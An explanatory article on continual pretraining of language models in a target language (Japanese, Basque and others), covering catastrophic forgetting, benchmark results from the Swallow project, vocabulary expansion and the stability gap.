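# Continual pretraining on a target language and catastrophic forgetting in instruction-tuned language models

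## What are continual pretraining, instruction tuning and catastrophic forgetting?

Continual pretraining, which some papers call continued pretraining, is the further training of an existing language model on raw text. Here the text is in one language that the model handles poorly, such as Basque or Japanese, called the target language. Developers choose this method because it costs far less than building a new model, and the model usually gets better at the language. But it can also damage the model's English, arithmetic and coding and, if developers have already turned the model into an assistant, its tendency to do what users ask. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The idea dates from 1989, when researchers studied it in networks trained on single-digit sums.

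### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. English words mostly stay whole, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

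During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability the model gave to that token. A model that gave probability 1 to every token that came next would have a loss of 0. For each weight (an adjustable number inside the network), the training program works out which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. This is called gradient descent, and all later training, including adaptation to a new language, uses the same kind of step.

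Papers often report perplexity instead of loss. With natural logarithms, perplexity is just the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = P(w_1,\dots,w_T)^{-1/T}$$

For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/128, the loss is about 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4. Roughly, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens each time. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text differently, because $T$ counts tokens. This matters when developers add target-language tokens to a model's vocabulary before adapting it.

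Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request of the same sort, this time about gravity. Instruction tuning fixes this. Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and compute the loss only on the response:

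$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ its response and $N$ the number of pairs. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, another name for this stage.) Preference training usually follows, in which the model sees two responses to a prompt and learns to favour the one that people, or another model, ranked higher. A newer stage rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All the training after pretraining that shapes behaviour is called post-training, and a model that has gone through instruction tuning, with or without the later stages, is an instruction-tuned model.

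Post-training also teaches the model to follow a chat template, a layout that uses special tokens to mark who is speaking and where an answer ends. When the model produces the end-of-answer token, the software stops generating and shows the reply to the user.

Continual pretraining uses the first formula again. Training continues as though the new corpus were the last part of the original one, and every token of the raw text counts towards the loss. This text, such as news articles and web pages, contains none of the chat template's markers. For a base model, this simply extends pretraining, but for an instruction-tuned model it reverses the usual order, because raw text now comes after the training that taught the model to be an assistant.

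### Why developers adapt a model instead of training one

Most pretraining text is English. Only 8 percent of the tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 were in other languages, according to *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual training scales. The effect shows when models are tested in other languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), da Silva and Eicher asked five models the same questions while varying the language of the evidence across 18 languages, and found that the models' abilities in English did not carry over fully to the others. *IndicIFEval* (2026) also reports that models followed checkable instructions less often in 14 Indic languages than in English.

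Language models translate some languages much better than others. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) measured how well text survives translation through a sequence of languages. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 91.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the runner-up scored 43.7.

Scarce training text is the most likely cause of the performance gaps between languages, though the evidence is mostly correlational. On the algorithmic puzzles of *XLGoBench* (2026), Tamil and Telugu showed the largest gaps, while GLM-5.1, whose Chinese developer emphasized Chinese, did at least as well in Chinese as in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) cites work in which models were better at finding information in long texts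 in Polish, Russian and the Romance languages than in English.

A developer who needs good Telugu can't count on model size alone. *IndicIFEval* found that the gap generally narrows in larger models and in more multilingual ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested 24 models on exam-style knowledge. Among open-weight models, on questions that need no regional knowledge, it found that larger models scored higher, but it found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language shrank. Both findings may hold, since the two benchmarks test different skills.

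The alternative, training a new model from scratch, takes a lot of compute and text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, and few languages have nearly that much text. An existing model already has grammar, facts and reasoning that partly transfer to the target language. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call continual pretraining more practical when computing power is limited, and name forgetting of general abilities as its main risk. Starting from an existing model doesn't always take less compute. *ATLAS* used 774 training runs to fit a formula for when starting from scratch is more efficient than starting from a multilingual model. Its largest models had 2 billion weights, so applying the formula to much bigger ones is an extrapolation.

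### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, accuracy on the old problems fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within one to five passes over the new ones. Five passes later it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right. Experiments on lists of word pairs had shown that people also forget when they learn competing material, but gradually. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same sudden loss in a range of other networks.

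The cause is that one set of weights stores everything. Sharing weights is what lets a network generalise from one case to another, and it also means that a change made for new data alters the response to old data. An invented example with two weights shows the steps. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and the weights $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ fit it exactly. The new example has input (1, 0) and target 3. The loss on it is $(w_1 - 3)^2$, with gradient $2(w_1 - 3)$ for the first weight and 0 for the second. With a step size of 0.25, each step moves $w_1$ halfway to 3:

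| Steps on new data | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New output (target 3) | Old output (target 2) | Squared error on old example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.06 |

The network can fit both examples perfectly with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$. Training on the new example alone never reaches this solution, because it doesn't change $w_2$ or penalise a wrong answer to the old example. Gradient descent does reach it if every step also includes the old example. Freezing $w_1$ would also protect the old answer, but the network could then never learn the new one.

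This tension between keeping and learning is known as the stability–plasticity problem. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained one network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell sharply as training on the second began. When they pulled every weight back towards its old value with equal force, the network remembered the first task much better but could not properly learn the second. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, pulls harder on the weights that mattered more for the old task, and with it the network learned the new task without losing the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly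 less well.

These findings may not fully apply to large language models, even though the same term is used for both. French's review describes early work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when a network was first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain, because new items then resembled what the network had already learned. A language model is pretrained in a similar way on a vast scale, and languages share a good deal of structure, so one might expect training on Japanese text to do only mild harm to its English.

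But French also says that trouble is most likely when new patterns have inputs that closely resemble old ones but require quite different outputs. Instruction following looks a lot like that case. Instruction tuning taught the model to follow a question with an answer, whereas on a web page the next line may well be another question. This is an argument by analogy, and only measurements on real models can show how much this conflict matters.

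Replay and LoRA are two of the many ways to limit forgetting. Replay mixes data like that of the original training into the new training data, as in the example above. French, who calls it rehearsal, reports that every version researchers had tried made forgetting less severe. Replay can be hard to use because developers who release a model's weights often do not release its training text. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026), a university lecture, puts the share of trainable weights at 0.1 to 1 percent. In a full update, every weight may change.

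### Measuring what a model has lost

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to compute the model's loss, or perplexity, on English text it has not trained on, before and after adaptation. Researchers treat any rise as forgetting. The test takes little compute and detects small changes, but it measures only next-token prediction, and a model can improve in perplexity and still fail at tasks.

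Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about. MMLU, one of the most common benchmarks, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine, and GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. Base models are usually tested with a few solved examples in the prompt. Learning a task from those examples without any change to the weights is called in-context learning, and adaptation can damage this ability too. Forgetting is measured as the score before adaptation minus the score after it. The difference can be negative because new training sometimes improves old abilities, an effect called backward transfer.

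Knowledge tests can miss the loss of assistant behaviour, so researchers also test instruction following. IFEval gives the model prompts with conditions that a program can check, and it scores whether the response meets them, not the quality of the writing. One prompt asks for an essay of more than 30 sentences on aluminium cans in food storage, containing the words "waste", "material" and "meal".

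A model that scores low on a test after adaptation may still have the knowledge being tested. For example, an adapted assistant can fail because it no longer ends its answers properly. In early work on forgetting, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how quickly networks could relearn old material, and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it after very little retraining. Later work showed that some forgetting is harder to reverse.

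Papers also differ in how they report a drop in score. If a model scores 60 percent on an English benchmark before adaptation and 48 percent after, the absolute loss is 12 percentage points and the relative loss is 20 percent. A weaker model that falls from 30 to 18 percent also loses 12 points, but 40 percent of its score. Guessing complicates the comparison further. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent, so the first model fell from 35 points above chance to 23, losing about a third of that margin, while the second fell below chance.

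## How much does further pretraining improve the target language?

Continual pretraining mostly teaches a model facts about the places where people speak the target language and improves its translation into that language. Arithmetic and coding improve less and sometimes get worse. Much of the evidence is on Japanese, because the Swallow Project, a team at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, has adapted successive generations of open models since 2023 and published the scores.

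### Llama 2 adapted to Japanese

Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) built the first Swallow models, described in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, by updating all the weights of Meta's base Llama 2 models on about 100 billion tokens. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Ninety percent of the tokens were Japanese, nearly all from web pages the team had extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The other ten percent, English web text and scientific papers, served as replay. The team then compared each model with its Llama 2 original on eight Japanese tests and six English ones. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after this training.

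| Weights | Japanese average | Japanese knowledge (NIILC) | Japanese arithmetic (MGSM) | English to Japanese | Japanese to English | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.0 → 39.4 | 34.1 → 59.7 | 7.6 → 12.4 | 17.8 → 25.1 | 17.4 → 15.1 | 49.0 → 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 → 46.3 | 41.7 → 64.0 | 13.2 → 20.4 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 54.0 → 49.2 |
| 70 billion | 48.3 → 55.3 | 52.6 → 69.6 | 35.6 → 48.4 | 26.4 → 30.4 | 24.0 → 23.0 | 62.7 → 60.4 |

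The Japanese average rose by about 7 points at every size. The largest gains by far were on NIILC, a set of encyclopedia-style questions, many of them about Japanese history, geography and public figures. Fujii and colleagues plotted the score on each question before and after training. Many answers went from wrong to right and few from right to wrong, so the models gained facts without losing many old ones. Summarisation scores hardly changed.

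The models got better at translating English into Japanese but slightly worse at translating Japanese into English. In a separate experiment, the team mixed in a corpus of about 22 million Japanese sentences paired with their English translations. This improved translation into Japanese by 9 to 24 percent and translation into English by 14 to 51 percent, with no consistent effect on other tasks.

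The team scored the models after roughly every 20 billion tokens to see how much text they needed. The average Japanese score rose at each step, with the largest gain over the first 20 billion tokens, and was still rising at 100 billion.

Arithmetic scores in the table rose by a third or more, which is odd because the further pretraining used Japanese web pages and a little English. Fujii and colleagues also scored models that other developers had adapted to Japanese from Mistral 7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Knowledge scores rose by 26 to 29 points in all three, much as they had for Llama 2, but arithmetic fell from 17.6 to 16.8 for Mistral, from 38.8 to 35.6 for the larger Qwen, and from 21.6 to 12.4 for the smaller one. All three had started with better Japanese arithmetic than the Llama 2 of similar size.

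### Which abilities come from Japanese text

Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, many of them members of the Swallow team, evaluated 35 base models on 19 Japanese and English tests in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024). Some of the models were English or multilingual, some were Japanese models built from scratch, and some were English models adapted to Japanese.

Saito and colleagues first checked whether models that do well on a test in English also do well on its Japanese counterpart. The correlation was 0.91 for school and university subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing code. NIILC scores correlated negatively with most English tests, and scores for translation into Japanese correlated with almost none of them.

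The team then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. One combined score accounted for 65 percent of the variation and drew about equally on nearly every test, so they read it as general ability. Another accounted for 15 percent and drew almost entirely on Japanese knowledge and translation into Japanese. Finally they computed a budget for each language, the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens in that language, and compared its logarithm with the combined scores:

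| Combined score | Correlation with English budget | Correlation with Japanese budget |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.92 | weak |
| Japanese knowledge and translation | 0.16 | 0.78 |

Saito and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants better mathematics or code in Japanese has no strong reason to use Japanese text, but that knowledge of Japan has to come from text in Japanese. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of English text from that of better data or better engineers, which developers who spend more on English text may also have. The three tests with the highest correlations are translations of their English counterparts, which could inflate the agreement, although the team calculated that chance overlap in the questions would matter little. The team got similar components when it repeated the analysis on the 20 models built from scratch, which suggests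 that the result doesn't merely reflect adapted models inheriting their arithmetic from an English parent.

The Llama 2 results are consistent with arithmetic ability carrying over from English. Before adaptation, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 on English arithmetic and 35.6 on the Japanese version. Afterwards it scored 48.7 and 48.4. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 24.0 in English and 13.2 in Japanese to 20.4 in both. Training on Japanese text seems to have let the models use their existing arithmetic ability in Japanese, up to the level of their English scores, which fell slightly. The comparison is rough because the Japanese test has only 250 of the problems and the prompts differed. On this reading, more Japanese web text would not improve the arithmetic of a model that already calculates about as well in Japanese as in English.

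### Llama 3.3 Swallow and the loss of code

A later model from the same team had much less room for improvement. According to the release page, *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (Swallow Project, 2025), the team started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, trained it further on raw text, and then instruction-tuned it again. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for the model after the raw-text training but before the second round of instruction tuning.

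| Japanese test | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | After continual pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 0.601 | 0.629 |
| Knowledge (NIILC) | 0.570 | 0.732 |
| News summarisation | 0.179 | 0.283 |
| English to Japanese translation | 0.278 | 0.327 |
| Arithmetic (MGSM) | | down 0.008 |
| Writing code (JHumanEval) | about 0.744 | 0.604 |

Eight of the ten scores went up. Arithmetic barely changed, as one would expect if the model could already do it in Japanese. The coding score fell by 14.0 points on a 100-point scale, even after the team changed the training data to reduce the loss. The team had first trained on Python files from The Stack v2, a public collection of source code, after removing files with syntax errors or low scores from an automatic style checker, and the model lost more than 20 points. The team then had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rewrite the files to follow Google's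 Python style guide and other good practice, and trained on the rewritten versions. In a trial on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training on rewritten code had raised scores by 5 points on the Japanese coding test and 9 on the English one. The final round of instruction tuning, which included a million coding exercises, raised the Japanese coding score to 0.700, still below Llama 3.3's original score.

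The kind of text matters as well as its language. The Swallow Project tested this by training Llama 3 8B four times on 50 billion tokens, each time with a different main source of Japanese text. One source was the project's general web corpus. Another was the tenth of that corpus that a classifier rated most educational. A third was educational pages of this kind that Google's Gemma 2 27B had rephrased as questions and answers.

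| Main training text | Knowledge (NIILC) | Exam questions (JMMLU) | Arithmetic (MGSM) | English to Japanese | Code (JHumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3 8B) | 40.0 | 45.6 | 33.2 | 22.0 | 33.1 |
| General web text | 56.3 | 46.9 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| Educational web text | 59.9 | 50.2 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| Questions and answers | 63.5 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 26.3 | 27.6 |
| Educational text plus questions and answers | 65.3 | 55.9 | 41.6 | 28.5 | 25.4 |

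General web text produced the pattern that Saito and colleagues would predict. Knowledge rose by 16 points and translation by 5, arithmetic stayed level, and code dropped by 9. Question-and-answer text, also in Japanese, added about 7 points to arithmetic, so the format, or the reasoning that Gemma wrote into it, must account for the difference. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, arithmetic and code suffered in both languages when the Swallow Project (2024) left Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic English textbooks, out of the training data for Llama 3 Swallow 8B.

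### A test on planning problems

All these tests use short questions, and the Swallow team ran them on its own models. *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,319 problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, in five sets translated from English into Japanese. A model has to write a Python program that sets up and solves each problem, and the answer counts only if the number is right. Jinnai ran seven reasoning models on both language versions, including Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion weights and the Swallow models that the Tokyo team had made from each.

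Averaged over all seven models, accuracy in Japanese was within half a point of accuracy in English, which supports the claim that mathematical skill carries over between languages. The comparison of Swallow with Qwen3 is less favorable to adaptation. Swallow trailed Qwen3 on the Japanese problems by 23.5 points at 8 billion weights and by 7.4 points at 32 billion, and it also trailed on the English problems.

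On OptMATH, one of the five sets, which has hard scheduling and siting problems, the effect reversed with model size. Swallow scored 6.1 points below Qwen3 at 8 billion weights and 25.6 points above it at 32 billion. The gap between languages also reversed. Qwen3 scored 3.5 points higher in Japanese than in English at the smaller size and 3.3 points lower at the larger, while Swallow scored 1.2 points lower in Japanese at the smaller size and 3.0 points higher at the larger. Jinnai takes this to mean that specialising in Japanese helps only when the model is big enough.

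The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. The Swallow models in the test had gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after their continual pretraining, so the gap reflects all of these steps. Much of the gap also has little to do with mathematics. On one set, the smaller Swallow model failed to put its program in the required code block on 47.5 percent of the Japanese problems, and many programs from both families called an outdated version of the solver library. When Jinnai switched to a different library on that set, Swallow scored higher than Qwen3 at both sizes. CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai made by training the smaller Swallow further on reasoning tasks, scored 85.0 on the Japanese version of that set, compared with 10.5 for the smaller Swallow itself. Since post-training can change a score by about 75 points, a gap of 7 or even 24 points is weak evidence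 about the effect of raw Japanese text.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

When a developer adapts a model to a language with its own script, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can use several tokens for a single character. Japanese uses Chinese characters, but Llama 2's tokenizer has individual tokens for only 700 of them. It splits 猫 ("cat") into three tokens, each of which represents one byte and has no meaning by itself. Japanese text therefore takes longer to generate and train on, and less of it fits in the prompt.

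Keeping the original vocabulary can make a model much less efficient in the target language. Tejaswi, Gupta and Choi (2024), in *Exploring Design Choices for Building Language-Specific LLMs*, adapted Llama 2 7B to Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and Tamil. With the original vocabulary, the model used an average of 155 tokens per sentence when translating into Hindi and 192 when translating into Tamil. With about 50,000 new tokens, it used 37 and 33, and it translated nearly five times as many Hindi sentences per second. About 10,000 new tokens would do for most purposes, since that was enough to encode each language roughly as compactly as English, and gains beyond that shrank. The right number also depends on the amount of training text. With 100,000 documents, adding more than 10,000 tokens did little to improve the Hindi scores, but with 200,000 documents, adding 50,000 gave better results on most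 tests.

Each new token needs a vector of numbers, an embedding, before training can start. A common method takes the pieces $t_1,\dots,t_n$ into which the old tokenizer would have split the new token $v$ and averages their embeddings:

$$E(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(t_i)$$

The embedding for 猫 would start as the average of the embeddings of its three byte tokens. Fujii and colleagues did this for the 11,176 tokens they added to Llama 2. Tejaswi and colleagues compared averaging with four other methods on Hindi. After further training, translation from English scored 25.2 with averaging and 17.8 with random starting values, against 8.2 for the original Llama 2. Two more elaborate methods scored 24.3 and 24.6, slightly below averaging.

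Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, explain why averages are safe. To choose the next token, a model computes a vector $h$ from the text so far and multiplies it with the output embedding $e_j$ of every token $j$. The highest product wins. Suppose the embedding $y$ of a new token is a weighted average of old ones, $y = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ are not negative and add up to 1. Then

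$$h^\top y = \sum_j \alpha_j\, h^\top e_j \le \max_j h^\top e_j$$

If a new token's output embedding is the average of old tokens' embeddings, its logit is the average of their logits and can't exceed the highest of them. So on text made of old tokens, the model keeps writing what it wrote before. Random embeddings don't guarantee this. When Mundra and colleagues gave Llama 2 random embeddings for its new tokens, it scored 0 on English question answering before any further training, compared with 76 to 78 with each of the other five methods.

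Mundra and colleagues then trained the models on 2.5 billion tokens, split equally between German, Russian, Hindi, Tamil and English. After this training, the best method depended on the model. In RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, plain averages soon caught up with methods that learn the weights $\alpha_j$ from data. In Llama 2, the learned methods stayed ahead on translation and question answering. The paper still concludes that simple methods are good enough, which fits its RoBERTa results better than its Llama 2 results.

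They also tracked RoBERTa's English scores during this training. The scores fell at first, even though a fifth of the text was English, then rose as training continued, without lowering scores in the other languages. This is encouraging, but RoBERTa has only 125 million weights and doesn't generate text, and they tracked English separately only for this model. After Tejaswi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Hindi alone, its score on an English test of factual knowledge had fallen from 73.2 to 62.2, while its score on English story understanding had risen by 3 points. They measured only once, at the end, so the factual knowledge score might recover with longer training.

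Adding tokens to the vocabulary has drawbacks too. When Fujii and colleagues trained Swallow with and without new tokens, most Japanese scores differed little, but summarisation was 5 to 15 percent worse with them at every model size. The Swallow Project stopped adding tokens when it moved to Llama 3, whose tokenizer covers 2,314 Chinese characters. In a trial, 48,000 extra tokens reduced the number of tokens needed for Japanese text by only 20 percent, compared with 42 percent for Llama 2. The team decided that this did not justify the lower scores and the difficulty of merging the model with others.

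### Does adaptation still pay?

Better tokenizers are one sign that newer general models need less further pretraining, and Tejaswi and colleagues found another in 2024. Llama 2 and Mistral improved up to twelvefold on translation into Hindi and Tamil, but Gemma 7B showed no notable gain. Google had trained Gemma on 6 trillion tokens, and it was already the best of the models in those languages. However, the study used at most a few hundred million tokens of new text, while the later Japanese projects used tens of billions.

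With that much text, adapted models kept an advantage over general models, but a smaller one than their gains over their own source models suggest. Llama 3.3 Swallow averaged 0.629 on the Japanese tests, against 0.623 for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of about the same size not adapted to Japanese. In Japanese conversation the instruction-tuned Qwen was well ahead, at 0.835 to 0.772. The Swallow Project reported in May 2025 that its adapted Gemma 2 9B matched the unadapted Gemma 2 27B on Japanese tasks. The project also reported that its smallest adapted model, Gemma 2 2B, scored almost the same as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller general model. A month later the Swallow Project (2025) recommended Qwen3-8B-Base for mathematics or code and its own adapted models for stronger Japanese.

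In February 2026, the Swallow Project released a version of Qwen3 32B that averaged 0.609 on its Japanese tests, the best of any open model with 32 billion weights or fewer. It beat the original Qwen3 32B on every task except translation from Japanese to English, where it was 0.1 points behind. These gains can't all be attributed to continual pretraining, because the Swallow version is a reasoning model with its own post-training.

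The lead was over the models on the leaderboard at the time. On 8 May the Swallow Project added newer general models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. It also dropped a mathematics test that had become too easy, added instruction following to the average and changed the automatic judge, so the February averages are not comparable with the new ones. The average also favours general models more than it may seem. Of its eight Japanese tests, one covers knowledge of Japan and two measure translation. The other five (exam questions, science, mathematics, code and instruction following) measure skills that a model can largely transfer from English. For a developer whose users mostly ask about Japanese law or local history, the knowledge test therefore matters more than the overall rank.

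## What does a base model lose when it is pretrained on the target language alone?

A base model trained further on the target language alone can lose much of its ability to learn in context. This also lowers its scores in the target language, because the tests rely on solved examples in the prompt. Developers usually mix in some English to preserve the model's English ability, as the Swallow team did with Llama 2. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tested how the added English affects performance in the target language.

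They trained each base model twice on the same target-language text, once with English added to make up 20 percent of the tokens and once with no English. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B because so little of its original training text was in the three target languages (0.03 percent in Indonesian and less than 0.005 percent in Basque and Arabic). The Basque text was the 4.7-billion-token corpus that Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Latxa*, their family of Basque models. The Arabic and Indonesian text came from CulturaX, a multilingual collection, in samples of about the same size. Each run updated all the model's weights for 10,000 steps and kept the original vocabulary. They repeated the Basque comparison on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

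### Equal perplexity, unequal scores

Continual pretraining lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity on held-out Basque text from 23.64 to 3.35 when the training data included English and to 3.58 when it did not. Including English gave slightly lower perplexity in three of the six pairs of runs and slightly higher perplexity in the rest. But the run with English scored higher on the target-language tests in every pair. The last three columns of the table are for Copain, the team's test of in-context learning.

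| Model and target language | Tests, before | Tests, with English | Tests, no English | Copain, before | Copain, with English | Copain, no English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.43 | 34.14 | 28.89 | 44.67 | 43.43 | 20.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.52 | 42.52 | 35.20 | 49.23 | 47.80 | 29.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.31 | 55.75 | 54.84 | 41.32 | 42.04 | 41.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.22 | 49.39 | 45.95 | 51.90 | 50.23 | 43.59 |
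| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.45 | 34.34 | 32.67 | 44.67 | 32.60 | 23.80 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.65 | 30.79 | 26.92 | 44.67 | 30.79 | 27.34 |

The Basque tests are multiple-choice questions on language proficiency, reading, trivia and public examinations, mostly with five solved examples in the prompt. Random guessing scores 25.59, and Llama 2 7B started barely above that. Training on Basque mixed with English added 6.7 points, while training on Basque alone added 1.5. Both runs had the same number of steps, but a fifth of the mixed run's tokens were English, so the Basque-only run processed more Basque.

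A model can get worse at exam prompts made of solved questions while its predictions on ordinary Basque keep improving, since these prompts look quite different from Basque articles. Earlier studies of models trained in one language had found that models with similar perplexity do about equally well on tasks, but perplexity here is measured on text like the training corpus.

### What Copain measures

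A model can fail a Basque exam question because it doesn't know enough Basque or because it can't make use of the solved examples in the prompt. Copain tests only the ability to use solved examples. Its prompts contain no instructions or sentences, just lists with an answer after each. One prompt gives the solved examples `85, 24, 63: 85`, `29, 47, 79: 79` and `59, 77, 41: 77`, then ends with `19, 81, 88:`. The model has to work out from the examples that the answer is the largest number, and write 88.

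Each of the seven tasks of this kind has 150 prompts. In three of them, the answer is the largest, smallest or middle of three numbers. In two, it is the only even number among odd ones or the only odd number among even ones. In the other two, it is the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. An answer counts only if it matches exactly.

It helps to know what a model could score without working out the task at all. Five tasks have three items in each list and two have four, so copying a random item would score

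$$\frac{1}{7}\left(5\cdot\frac{1}{3}+2\cdot\frac{1}{4}\right)\approx 31\%$$

The original Llama 2 7B therefore scored only about 14 points above random copying. After training on Basque alone, it scored 11 points below random copying, so it probably often failed to reply with any item from the list.

### The first thousand steps

In the Basque-only run of Llama 2 7B, the Copain score dropped to nearly zero in the first few steps, then climbed slowly to only 20.12 by the end of training. When the training data also included English, the score fell slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed level.

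The Basque tests showed the difference much later. Accuracy in the run with English jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and in the Basque-only run the jump never came. To find out whether the damage had begun earlier, Elhady and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answer letters:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(a_i \mid c_i, q_i)}$$

$c_i$ stands for the solved examples in the prompt, $q_i$ for the question and $a_i$ for a letter such as B. They computed the perplexity separately for correct and incorrect letters. With English in the training data, the perplexity of incorrect letters rose early on while that of correct letters stayed level or fell slightly, as should happen when a model learns to tell them apart. Without English, both rose sharply in the first few steps and stayed high, with a much smaller gap between them.

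If correct and incorrect letters become less probable at the same time, the probability must have gone to tokens that are not answer letters, so the model was no longer predicting a letter at that point in the prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this directly, because the scoring program picks the most probable of the four letters, however low its probability. Llama 2 7B's accuracy also had almost no room to fall, because it started within two points of chance. But to score well later, a model has to connect each letter with the option next to it and use the solved examples to interpret the question. Neither skill is specific to one language, but a model that has become worse at them makes less use of the Basque it has learned, which lowers its scores in Basque.

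The weights also moved early. The team measured how far each layer's weights were from their starting values and averaged over the layers. This distance was 7 times larger in the Basque-only run than in the run with English at step 100, and 15 times larger at step 1,000. The Basque-only run's weights moved further in the first ten steps than the other run's did in all 10,000. That is surprising because the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was rising from near zero over the first 1,000 steps and must still have been tiny at step 10.

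### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, had described a similar early drop in image classifiers and named it the stability gap. They trained networks on one task after another, used replay to protect the old tasks, and tested after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after each switch and then partly recovered. On one benchmark with 20 tasks, the final average accuracy was 32.9 percent, but accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen to an average minimum of 0.5 percent during training.

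The drop was deeper when the tasks were less alike. In an experiment on handwritten digits, each new task showed the digits rotated by a further fixed angle. As the angle increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average minimum accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3 to 69.2 percent.

De Lange and colleagues explain this by splitting the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that preserves the old ones:

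$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{stability}}$$

At the moment of the switch, the network already fits the old data, so the stability part is close to zero and the new data alone determines how the weights change. The same happens in the two-weight example from the first section, even if every step includes both the old and new examples. The old example has no error at the start, so the first step is the same as without replay and raises its squared error from 0 to 1. At the second step, replay reduces the error to 0.25. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), performance on the old data drops even when training replays all of it. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also found this drop in agents that learn from rewards.

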